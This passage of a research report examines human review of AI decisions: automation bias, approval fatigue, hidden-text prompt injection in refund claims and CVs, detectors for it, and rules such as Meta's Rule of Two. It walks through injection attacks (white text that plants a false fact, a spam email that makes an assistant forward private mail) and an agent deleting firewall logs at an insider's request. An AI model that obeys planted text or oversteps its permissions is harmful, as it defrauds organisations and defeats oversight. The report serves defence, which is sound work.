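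According to the paper's text, in 14 of the 16 tasks people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when overseeing the agent than when acting alone. But its table shows an improvement in ten tasks, no change in four and a worse result in two. In the four ties, everyone avoided the manipulation either way. The largest gain came with harmful default settings, which 33% of people avoided alone and 80% avoided when overseeing the agent. When information was buried where few people look, 20% avoided the manipulation alone and 33% did with the agent. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a result by nine percentage points.

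The comparison is with people working alone, so it does not show how much the overseer improved on the agent's own performance. The researchers had picked Operator because it resisted dark patterns best of the six agents they tested, so some of the improvement may have come from the agent itself. Some of it came from the overseers' caution. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided traps they had not noticed.

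Participants noticed less manipulation when overseeing an agent than when working alone. Asked whether they had seen anything manipulative, they answered no 66% of the time as overseers and 59% of the time on their own. The overseers followed the agent's path through the page and ignored the rest, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. One said that the agent had clicked on a product and "I did not even see other ones."

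### Reviewers who get a model's advice

Recruiters and loan officers usually see a recommendation together with the case. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how such recommendations affect people in 1,526 screening exercises with 528 participants. In each exercise, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five invented CVs and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers matched four of the candidates for quality, two of them white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men. They included a fifth, unqualified candidate to disguise the purpose of the study.

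The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so they could set the bias exactly. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. They did so whether the bias matched common stereotypes or reversed them. Some could still be influenced even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

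In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. If those reviewers behave like the participants in her study, their review does little to remove bias from the AI's recommendations.

The study's design probably made participants more willing to follow the software's recommendations. The four candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by accepting the recommended one, whereas a recruiter might resist if the software recommended a clearly weaker candidate. But a sentence planted in one of several similar CVs can produce the same kind of recommendation, and the recruiter has no obvious reason to reject it.

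An earlier experiment seems at first to contradict this one. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for a job or a loan, in 12 pairs each. A third had no AI help, a third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

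These professionals followed neither model closely. Even when the model's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicants had performed, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. The researchers describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to override a machine.

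The discriminatory advice still changed the outcome. The professionals favoured women when they worked without AI, but discriminated against women and Italians when they used the generic model. They followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

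Participants in one experiment followed the machine closely and those in the other often ignored it, but scepticism did not protect against the bad advice in either. A useful reviewer has to reject bad recommendations more often than good ones. Someone who rejected 45% of all recommendations at random would catch 45% of the bad ones, more than most reviewers in these experiments did, but would protect nobody, because she would also reject 45% of the honest cases.

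A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of good decisions that the reviewer wrongly stops. *EduPanel* (2026) reports both. Experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, so they could clearly tell good ratings from bad but still missed more than half of the errors.

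### Automation bias, approval fatigue and rarity

Researchers usually give three explanations for these misses, which have different remedies. Telling them apart takes experiments that change one factor at a time.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. An experimenter can isolate it by giving the same reviewers right and wrong recommendations in a short session, with enough wrong ones that their rarity can't explain why reviewers miss them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes such an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

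When the suggestion was right, the radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers graded only 20% correctly, moderately experienced readers 25%, and the most experienced 45%. Neither rare errors nor a long session explains the drop, because almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong and there were only 50 images. The radiologists plainly had the skill to grade such images, but the wrong suggestions swayed them.

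Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests accumulate. To isolate it, researchers have to keep the bad request the same and vary the number of requests before it. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is the clearest measurement of this kind. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity, an AI search company, joins Anthropic in naming approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

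Fatigue cannot be the main reason the testers did so badly. They approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If they had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would have caught about 17% overall instead of 13.6%. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts would have prevented only a small part of the failures.

The fall may be due to learned expectations as well as fatigue. A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts is more tired, but has also learned that dangerous prompts are rare. Anthropic's design cannot separate these effects because both grew with the number of prompts.

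People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed two experiments, neither involving AI, in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The images came from a single set of 300, and the students knew before each block what share of the cells would be cancerous.

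In the first experiment, 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells in a block were cancerous, and each student saw all three kinds of block in random order. The rarer the cancerous cells were, the larger the share students missed. Tiredness could not explain this pattern, because the order was random. In the second experiment, one group worked through 12 blocks with 10% cancerous cells and another through 12 blocks with 90%. The 10% group missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, far more than the 90% group, although the sessions were the same length. Automation bias played no part either, because no machine made recommendations.

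People have a sensible reason to behave like this. Suppose a reviewer catches 44% of bad decisions and wrongly objects to 10% of good ones, the same rates as the experts in *EduPanel*. If a quarter of 1,000 decisions are bad, she stops 110 bad ones and 75 good ones, so most of her objections are right. If 1% are bad, roughly the share of CVs in which Zhang and colleagues found hidden text, she stops four or five bad decisions and 99 good ones, so about 96% of her objections are mistaken. A reviewer who keeps hearing that she was wrong to object will object less, and will miss more of the few bad decisions.

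More reviewers do not necessarily help. When Epping and colleagues combined the students' answers by majority vote, the groups usually beat individuals, but not on cancerous cells at 10% prevalence. If each reviewer recognises a bad decision with probability *p*, and the reviewers err independently, a majority of three recognises it with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. At the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers, a majority of three would catch about 5%. A rule that lets any one of the three stop the decision does much better, at about 35%, but it also adds up the false alarms of all three. Both figures assume that the reviewers err independently. Reviewers who share the same experience of rarity will tend to miss the same cases, so the gain from the veto would be smaller.

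The effect depends on what a reviewer has recently seen as well as on the true rate. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for prizes. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the real work throughout, but for some workers the researchers raised their share from 20% to 50% in the images that came with feedback. Those workers missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work. An organisation could do something similar by mixing known bad cases into a reviewer's queue, but this would also produce more false alarms.

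In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a program that had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. A single success may have been enough to restore their trust, but the evidence is weak because only six people contributed to the second figure.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who mostly supervise a machine gradually lose the skills they need to correct it. One-off experiments cannot measure this slow decline. A clerk who has not decided a claim herself for two years may be worse at recognising a false one than she was when she started. Their position paper draws on decades of automation research by other people, and nobody has yet shown the effect over years in reviewers of AI decisions.

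### When people did add protection

The best human result in any of these agent studies came from people with no software background. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had participants supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

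This is more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, under almost opposite conditions. Nearly 40% of the actions were bad, and participants spent under two and a half minutes on their decisions in total. They knew what they had asked the assistant to do, and each prompt described the action in plain words, including the recipient or the amount. Yan did not vary these conditions separately, so the study cannot show which mattered most.

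The experiment gives some evidence against the simplest account of fatigue, because showing people fewer prompts in a short session did not make them more careful. Another 44 participants saw only ten prompts because a model had already allowed eight harmless actions. They faced the same seven bad actions as the group that reviewed all 18, and blocked 53.9% of them, slightly less than that group did.

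The kind of action made a much larger difference. About 79% of those asked to approve every action refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. People seem to have decided by whether an action bothered them or looked helpful. Some may have been glad of the call, so a few of these approvals may not have been mistakes. But a manipulated refund also looks reasonable, so a reviewer who relies on a sense of alarm will miss it.

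Skill also helped in experiments other than Dratsch's. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. They did not check more often, but they better understood what their checks revealed. In case review, clerks rarely learn which of the claims they approved were false.

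Reviewers also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a defect they fixed and 5.8 on one they missed. Part of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference does not show that reviewers would have caught more defects with more time. In Tang and colleagues' study, overseers almost always examined an action when the agent stopped to ask them about it, as it did before placing an order. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. All this suggests that reviewers pay better attention to a few questions about important decisions than to a steady stream of small ones, though no experiment here compared the two. Changing what the reviewer sees on the screen may help too.

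A 2024 meta-analysis pooled 106 experiments to study a broader question: whether a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups' average performance in standard deviations. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI system (+0.46), but did worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better (−0.54).

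The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely new experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human audits were small. The estimated loss rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments measured the AI system alone. Results were better where people and AI divided the task, but the researchers warn that this may reflect other features of those experiments.

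These averages suggest that if a retailer has a strong model, a clerk who can overrule every refund decision may make decisions on honest claims slightly worse. The clerk could help with manipulated claims, because a model that has obeyed a hidden instruction judges that claim worse than the clerk would, and the 2024 analysis found that people help when they are better judges than the model. But that analysis compared whole experiments, in which one side was generally stronger. To gain the same benefit, the clerk would have to recognise the few claims the model gets wrong, while it is right on nearly all the others.

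A clerk would also have to catch bad decisions with worse evidence than most of these reviewers had. Anthropic's testers could see the dangerous command, and the programmers could read the code, but a clerk cannot see white text on a white page.

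## What does a reviewer need to see to judge independently of the model?

A clerk at the furniture retailer decides claims based on what her screen shows, and the model often writes most of it. The retailer needs her most when someone has manipulated the model, which is also when the model's account of a claim is least reliable. The version of the £900 sofa claim with a planted fact shows how the manipulation reaches her.

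1. Software extracts the text of the repairer's report, including the white service log entry about a call two days after delivery.
2. The model compares the entry with the thirty-day rule and returns APPROVE, £900.
3. The model writes a summary for the clerk: "Frame broken on arrival. Customer phoned after two days. Within policy." It adds a confidence score of 96%.
4. The clerk checks the summary against the rule, finds both conditions met, and approves.
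5. The software pays.

The clerk applied the rule correctly to false facts, and more care would not have helped her. An honest customer whose sofa did arrive broken, and who did phone after two days, would produce the same summary. If honest and manipulated claims look identical on the screen, a clerk who stops a share *a* of the honest ones will, on average, stop the same share of the manipulated ones:

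catch rate = false-alarm rate = *a*

A clerk who queries 5% of these claims stops 5% of the fraud. She would have to hold up half the honest customers to stop half the fraud. Training and rest cannot change this, because they do not change the information on her screen.

The reviewer needs a fact that the customer could not have written. The retailer's telephone log has no call from him in the week after delivery, and ordinary software can search that log without the model. The screen should therefore show whether each statement came from the retailer's records, the customer's documents or the model. The confidence score should be labelled as coming from the model. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends displaying such scores. In the sofa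 claim, though, the planted line would probably raise the score.

### What the page shows and what the software reads

A PDF stores text with instructions about its font, size, colour and position, which a viewer uses to draw the page. Extraction software usually collects the text and ignores the instructions, so it also picks up white type, one-point type and text in layers that the viewer does not draw.

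A clerk who cannot see the hidden text in the repairer's report judges the claim as though nobody had tampered with it, but she also cannot tell why the model's decision differs from hers. She sees a loose leg, a seven-month-old order and a firm APPROVE from the model, and may conclude either that the model is wrong or that its decision reflects something she missed. EDPS (2025) warns that people who feel unqualified to challenge a system may defer to its apparent expertise.

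Zhang and colleagues, who found hidden text in about 1% of CVs, built two detectors that expose this gap. Their Visual Discrepancy Analyzer turns each page into an image and extracts the text separately. A model that can read images then lists any extracted text missing from the images and judges whether somebody hid it deliberately. The Hybrid Cascade Detector first uses ordinary code to measure the size of each piece of text, how far its colour is from the background, how much the pixels around it vary and how much ink appears. About 2% of CVs fail one of these tests. A language model then reads only the suspicious excerpts and judges whether they are manipulation or formatting accidents.

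The researchers compared the detectors on 62,029 CVs that both had processed, and checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | CVs flagged | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Hybrid detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Visual detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |

Based on these samples, the estimated precision, the share of flags that are correct, was 92.7% for the visual detector and 86.1% for the hybrid one. The samples also imply that about 724 of the flagged CVs contained hidden text. The hybrid detector found about 94% of those and the visual detector about 77%. These percentages don't account for any CVs with hidden text that both detectors missed. The hybrid detector took 1.35 seconds and cost a hundredth of a cent per CV, while the visual detector took about 25 seconds and cost 1.3 cents.

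A reviewer can recognise both detectors' false alarms if she sees the flagged passage and the original page. The hybrid detector flagged decorative text, scraps of watermark and unusual headers, which a person can recognise by reading the excerpt. The visual detector sometimes reported that plainly visible text was hidden, which a person can see is wrong by looking at the page. Both detectors return the suspicious passage with their verdict, which made checking by hand much easier for Zhang and colleagues. For unflagged CVs, they had to compare all the extracted text with the page.

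A clerk's screen could therefore show the page with the spot marked and the hidden words beside it in ordinary type. It could also show what the model decides without those words. If the decision changes from APPROVE to REFUSE, the clerk knows why the original recommendation looked odd. The screen should present the flag as a question, because about one in seven of the hybrid detector's flags is wrong and an honest applicant may have used an untidy template.

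General detectors that read only the text did badly on CVs. In a test on 10,000 CVs, 1% of them manipulated, PromptArmor found 7% of the manipulated CVs and PromptGuard found 5%. DataSentinel found 87%, but it flagged more than 90% of all the CVs. The test favoured the new detectors, because the researchers had chosen manipulated CVs that both had already flagged. Still, a planted list of skills reads like any other, so a detector needs data showing that the list was invisible.

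Zhang and colleagues assumed that applicants could not observe the screening system, so their precision figures may not hold against someone who writes to evade these detectors. Both detectors also rely on a model that reads the outsider's text. As a precaution, an organisation could show reviewers every excerpt that ordinary code had marked, even if the model classified it as harmless. At the rates in this study, that would roughly double the number of flagged CVs. Neither detector would flag the false claim about a telephone call if the customer typed it in black.

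### Putting the original beside the summary

The simplest remedy is to show the clerk the customer's documents as well as the model's account. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a similar screen for cases in which a court rules against a defendant who has not responded. Participants in a simulation saw the legal requirements and links to the case files, and one group also saw an AI system's recommendations with citations. All participants had ten minutes per case, whereas court staff typically spend about four. If time ran out, the website marked any undecided requirement as satisfied. A refund system with that default would pay claims that nobody had finished reviewing, so it should hold the payment until the review is finished.

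Links to the originals help only if people use them well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays a log of its steps and screenshots.

In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and decided whether to accept the results. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed two. Another task was to work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price it could not find. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer.

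The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text citing its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements for a correct answer plus the assumptions the agent had made. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, so the ranking may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

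For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the log and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged answers with the old screen and with the new one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. The gain came from correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the old screen and none with the new one.

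With the new screen, people who spotted an error took about 230 seconds instead of 271. But the screen also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green check marks contributed. The marks repeated the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met received a green mark. A refund screen would have the same flaw if the model ticked "reported within thirty days". Ordinary code should set the tick wherever it can check the fact, and the item should otherwise stay blank. The study covered ordinary mistakes by the agent, not deception by outsiders.

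Explanations can mislead in a similar way. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of machine recommendations. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, their choices were significantly less accurate. The same paper cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance, particularly when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had money at stake.

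The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. That is somewhat reassuring about experienced clerks, although wrong suggestions also swayed the radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment.

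An explanation is most useful if it makes the decision easier to check. A clerk has nothing to look at when the model writes, "The claim meets the policy because the customer reported the damage promptly." If it writes, "The report date comes from the service entry on page 2," she can turn to that page and see that the date is missing.

### Judging before seeing the model's answer

The retailer can also hide the model's recommendation until the clerk has recorded her own decision. In the sofa claim, she reads the report and the order record and enters REFUSE. The model's APPROVE then appears, and the disagreement gives her reason to suspect that something in the file affected the model and not her, even if she hasn't seen the white text. The screen can then show her the extracted text.

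EDPS suggests that, when the task is not urgent, reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's. It also says that delaying the system's assessment, as some AI-assisted radiology does, can reduce automation bias. The evidence it cites comes from medicine, where the system's errors are not caused by tampering. A test with deliberately altered files would be more relevant to claims.

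The order in which a reviewer sees the evidence and the model's verdict matters even when she has both. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a false earlier verdict could change an AI judge's decision although the judge could inspect the underlying evidence. Those judges were models, but Dratsch's radiologists were swayed too, with the image in front of them. Suppressing the influence of earlier verdicts on the AI judges also removed helpful corrections. A clerk should therefore be free to revise her first answer after seeing the model's, since the model will often be right when they disagree. The EDPS recommends a formal procedure for such disagreements, with referral to senior management where necessary.

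Recording a reviewer's answers before and after seeing the model's also makes deference measurable. An external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show how often officers agreed with the recommendation and how often they deferred to it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment comparing people at the US Military Academy with the general public, used a design that separates the two. Participants identified an aircraft, saw a recommendation that was right or wrong at random, and then confirmed or revised their answer. A retailer that stored both answers could count how often clerks abandoned a correct decision after seeing the model's. However, the clerk must read every referred case in full, so the model saves her no reading time.

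### Who writes the request

Before a system acts, the approver needs a description of the action. The model could write it, for example "Refund for faulty sofa, as agreed with the customer". Ordinary code could instead fill in a template from the payment order, so that the model has no influence over the wording: "Pay £900. Order delivered 212 days ago. Claim received today."

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compared the two approaches under attack, using 15 language models as approvers. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read text that code had generated from the action. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they read the code-generated text, mostly because the test material contained placeholders instead of real message text. No people took part, so the size of the benefit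 for a clerk is unknown. Even so, this is the only one of these design choices that the researchers discussed here tested against an attacker.

Text generated by code describes the action accurately but doesn't show whether the action is justified. "Pay £900" accurately describes the manipulated refund, but the clerk still needs the delivery date and the telephone log to know to refuse it.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

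The case for having people approve plans is that Claude Code's users objected to plans far more often than to single permission prompts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found a weakness in how people use plans, based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who used coding agents at work at least weekly. Many of them drafted a plan with the agent, divided the work into small pieces, and then rarely watched the agent carry it out.

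When the agent returned its work, several reviewers treated its plan as a faithful record of what it had done and checked the plan instead of the code. Some took passing tests as proof of correctness, and some skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. Others trusted the agent in areas they did not know, where they were least able to catch a mistake. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar, but two models that had read the same doctored report could agree because it had misled them both.

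Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to more work than anyone could read in full. The developers also varied their effort. One read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and they mostly delegated small tasks. The interviews describe habits and do not measure how many errors got through, so they do not show how well plan approval works under attack.

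The design's logic suggests that it could resist an attack only if the agent writes its plan before it reads the untrusted input and software then holds it to that plan. Suppose a clerk approves a plan to match invoices to existing purchase orders and prepare payments to known suppliers. If an invoice contains a hidden order to add a new supplier, the software can block that step because it is not in the plan. The software would not block the manipulated sofa claim, because processing it is part of a good plan, "Apply the refund rule to each claim."

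### Planted test cases

A retailer can test how well its clerks and screens work by planting known bad claims. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage. EDPS recommends the technique because feedback on what they catch keeps reviewers engaged. Its checklist includes planting anomalies regularly and recording the accuracy and speed of each response. It also calls for periodic tests of how people decide without the system, which could reveal the gradual loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues fear.

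The retailer would put manipulated claims into the normal queue, use a fixed limit to block their payment, and count how many the clerks stop. Measuring the catch rate reliably takes more cases than managers might expect. If clerks stop 10 of 20 planted claims, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. If they stop 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%.

Planting bad claims also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. If 1% of real claims are bad and the retailer adds one planted claim for every 20 real ones, the share of bad claims in the queue rises to nearly 6%. Because of the prevalence effect, the clerks would probably catch a larger share than usual while the planting continued. An annual exercise would achieve little if alertness fades as quickly as it seemed to among the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied.

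The same cases could be used for the missing tests of human review under attack. The retailer could show one group of clerks only the model's summary and another group the original documents with the source of each fact marked. It could then compare how many manipulated claims and how many honest ones each group stopped. The manipulated claims would have to include lies in visible text, because a hidden-text detector would not catch those.

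## Which decisions should go to a person first?

A clerk who has the customer's documents and the retailer's own records can stop some manipulated claims, but only those that reach her. She can't check every claim this way, so the retailer needs a rule for which claims to send her. A fraudster who guesses the rule will try to submit claims that the rule leaves to the software.

Organisations can choose which decisions a person reviews first based on the decision's size, whether it can be undone, where the text came from, the model's confidence, or a detector's alarm, or they can choose at random. These rules differ most in how much the outsider who wrote the input controls what triggers a review. For example, an outsider cannot change the price of a sofa in the retailer's database, but can influence the model's confidence through the text they write.

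### Stakes and reversibility

The simplest rule is to send large decisions to a person. The retailer's software pays refunds below a threshold, say £500, at once and holds the rest for review. Nothing the customer writes can lower the price if the software takes it from the order record. But if a model sorts claims into minor and serious ones instead, he can try to persuade it that a serious claim is minor.

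He can also keep each claim small enough that no clerk sees it. Twenty false claims of £90 bring in £1,800, twice the price of the sofa. The retailer can make this harder by adding up claims per customer, address and bank account, and referring the claim that takes any total past £500 to a clerk. He then needs a new identity after every five £90 claims.

A rule based on reversibility sends a person the actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a record or sending data outside the organisation. This rule may miss fraudulent refunds, which a retailer can in principle reclaim, but only if somebody notices the problem. Suppose the retailer audits 5% of paid claims, always recognises a false one, and then recovers 80% of the money. It gets back 4% of what fraudsters take on average, so a false £900 claim for a sofa still costs it about £864. The retailer would do better to pay only once its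 courier has collected the sofa, which also lets someone inspect it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued jointly in May 2026 with the cyber security agencies of the other Five Eyes countries (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), combines both criteria. The agencies tell operators to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval wherever an error would have serious consequences. Their examples are system resets, data leaving the network and the deletion of critical records. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They leave each operator to decide how much impact is too much.

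The agencies are firmer that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. One of their scenarios suggests why. A malicious insider asks an agent that installs security patches to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, which investigators would need after an attack. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. If the agent could choose when to ask for approval, it would base that decision on the same request. The agencies want a person to review any request to delete logs, even one the agent would treat as harmless.

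Elsewhere the guidance recommends that agents stop and escalate by default when a situation is uncertain, which seems to let the agent influence which decisions get reviewed. The two pieces of advice are compatible as long as the agent can add a review when it is unsure but can never remove one because it is confident.

In its 2026 list, OWASP assumes that an outsider will eventually get past the model's instructions. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it therefore advises developers to limit what the model may do and what its output may reach. OWASP moved "excessive agency", its term for a system with more tools, permissions or autonomy than its job needs, from sixth place to third. It also recommends human approval of high-impact actions and checking a claim against an authoritative source before acting on it, according to a summary by the security firm Citadelo (2026). In a separate list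 for AI agents, OWASP calls for "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, bounded task.

Citadelo's checklist counts paying as a high-impact action, along with sending, deleting, deploying code and changing permissions. Following it literally would send the refund for the £80 lamp to a clerk. A retailer that wants any automatic refunds has to set an amount below which it accepts the risk.

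### Where the text came from

A taint is a mark that ordinary software keeps to show that untrusted input has entered the material a model is working from. The software can then refuse to carry out certain actions without a person's approval. An outsider cannot remove the mark by persuading the model, because the model does not control it. He can only try to avoid the mark by bringing his text in through a source that the software wrongly trusts, such as a delivery note he filled in months ago that is stored in a retailer's own database.

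David C passes on a stricter version of this idea from an exchange on X between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. One test is whether the organisation would put the action on a button that any outsider could press. A retailer might offer a button that reports damage or books a collection, and some would even offer one that refunds £10 without questions. None would offer one that refunds a sofa, so a model that has read a customer's claim should not be able to issue that refund either.

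However, a rule that refers every tainted decision to a person would refer all the decisions in this report, because every refund claim, CV and court filing comes from outside. The rule is far more selective for an office assistant that only occasionally reads a stranger's email.

The retailer can make taint more useful by tracking it for each fact instead of each claim. The lamp refund depends on the price, the delivery date, the date of the report and the damage. The retailer's records contain the price and delivery date, and they show that the form arrived two days after delivery. In the sofa claim, the only evidence of a timely report is a line in the customer's attachment. Software could refer a claim to a person whenever a deciding fact should appear in the retailer's records but rests only on the customer's word. It would then refund the lamp and hold the sofa claim.

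In both claims, the retailer has only the customer's word for the damage, so a customer who lies only about the damage gets past this rule.

#### The Rule of Two

The best-known rule of this kind for agents is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published on 31 October 2025. It lists three properties:

- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] The agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
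- [C] The agent can change state, meaning alter something outside itself, or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. A session lasts until the model starts again with an empty prompt. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs a person to approve its actions or "another reliable means of validation".

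Meta's example is an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, that summarises new messages, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email telling the bot to gather private messages and forward them to him. This works because the bot reads strangers' mail (A), can see the inbox (B) and can send messages (C). The developer can prevent the attack by removing any one of these. The bot could read only mail from trusted senders, run in a test environment without real data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An email assistant is much less useful if it ignores strangers or can't see the inbox, so many developers would probably choose the last option, which may rely on human review. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

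The rule draws partly on Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out that lets an attacker steal the data. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) liked the rule because it also covers actions other than theft, but he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data.

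Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter to its user's security, for example inside an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the Rule of Two depend on what counts as sensitive. If the account that pays refunds is a sensitive system, an agent that can pay refunds has both B and C. For automated decisions, the rule then simplifies to requiring a person's approval for anything that matters once a model has read untrusted text.

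A developer who takes B to mean private data can easily misapply Meta's rule. The isolated CV screener that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues designed cannot access anyone else's data, so it appears to pass, even though a candidate can still raise their own score. Meta warns that the rule does not protect against lower-consequence results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer, but a CV screener's answer is the decision about the candidate.

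### How sure the model is

If nobody were trying to mislead the model, the obvious decisions to send to a person would be the ones it is likely to get wrong. The classic rule comes from C. K. Chow, who in the 1950s studied when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a smudged letter instead of guessing. Under Chow's rule, a system decides automatically only when the expected loss from an error is less than the loss from referral.

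Suppose a clerk's review costs the retailer £5, paying a false claim for the sofa costs £900, and refusing an honest customer costs £200 in complaints and lost business. If *q* is the probability that the claim is valid, then

expected cost of paying = (1 − *q*) × £900

expected cost of refusing = *q* × £200

The retailer should pay automatically when the first figure is below £5, which means *q* is above 99.4%, and refuse automatically when the second is below £5, which means *q* is below 2.5%. The clerk should review everything in between. The payment threshold already depends on the amount at stake, so for an £80 lamp *q* only has to be above 93.75%. These figures assume that the clerk is always right. If she makes mistakes, their expected cost should be added to the cost of referral, and fewer cases are worth referring.

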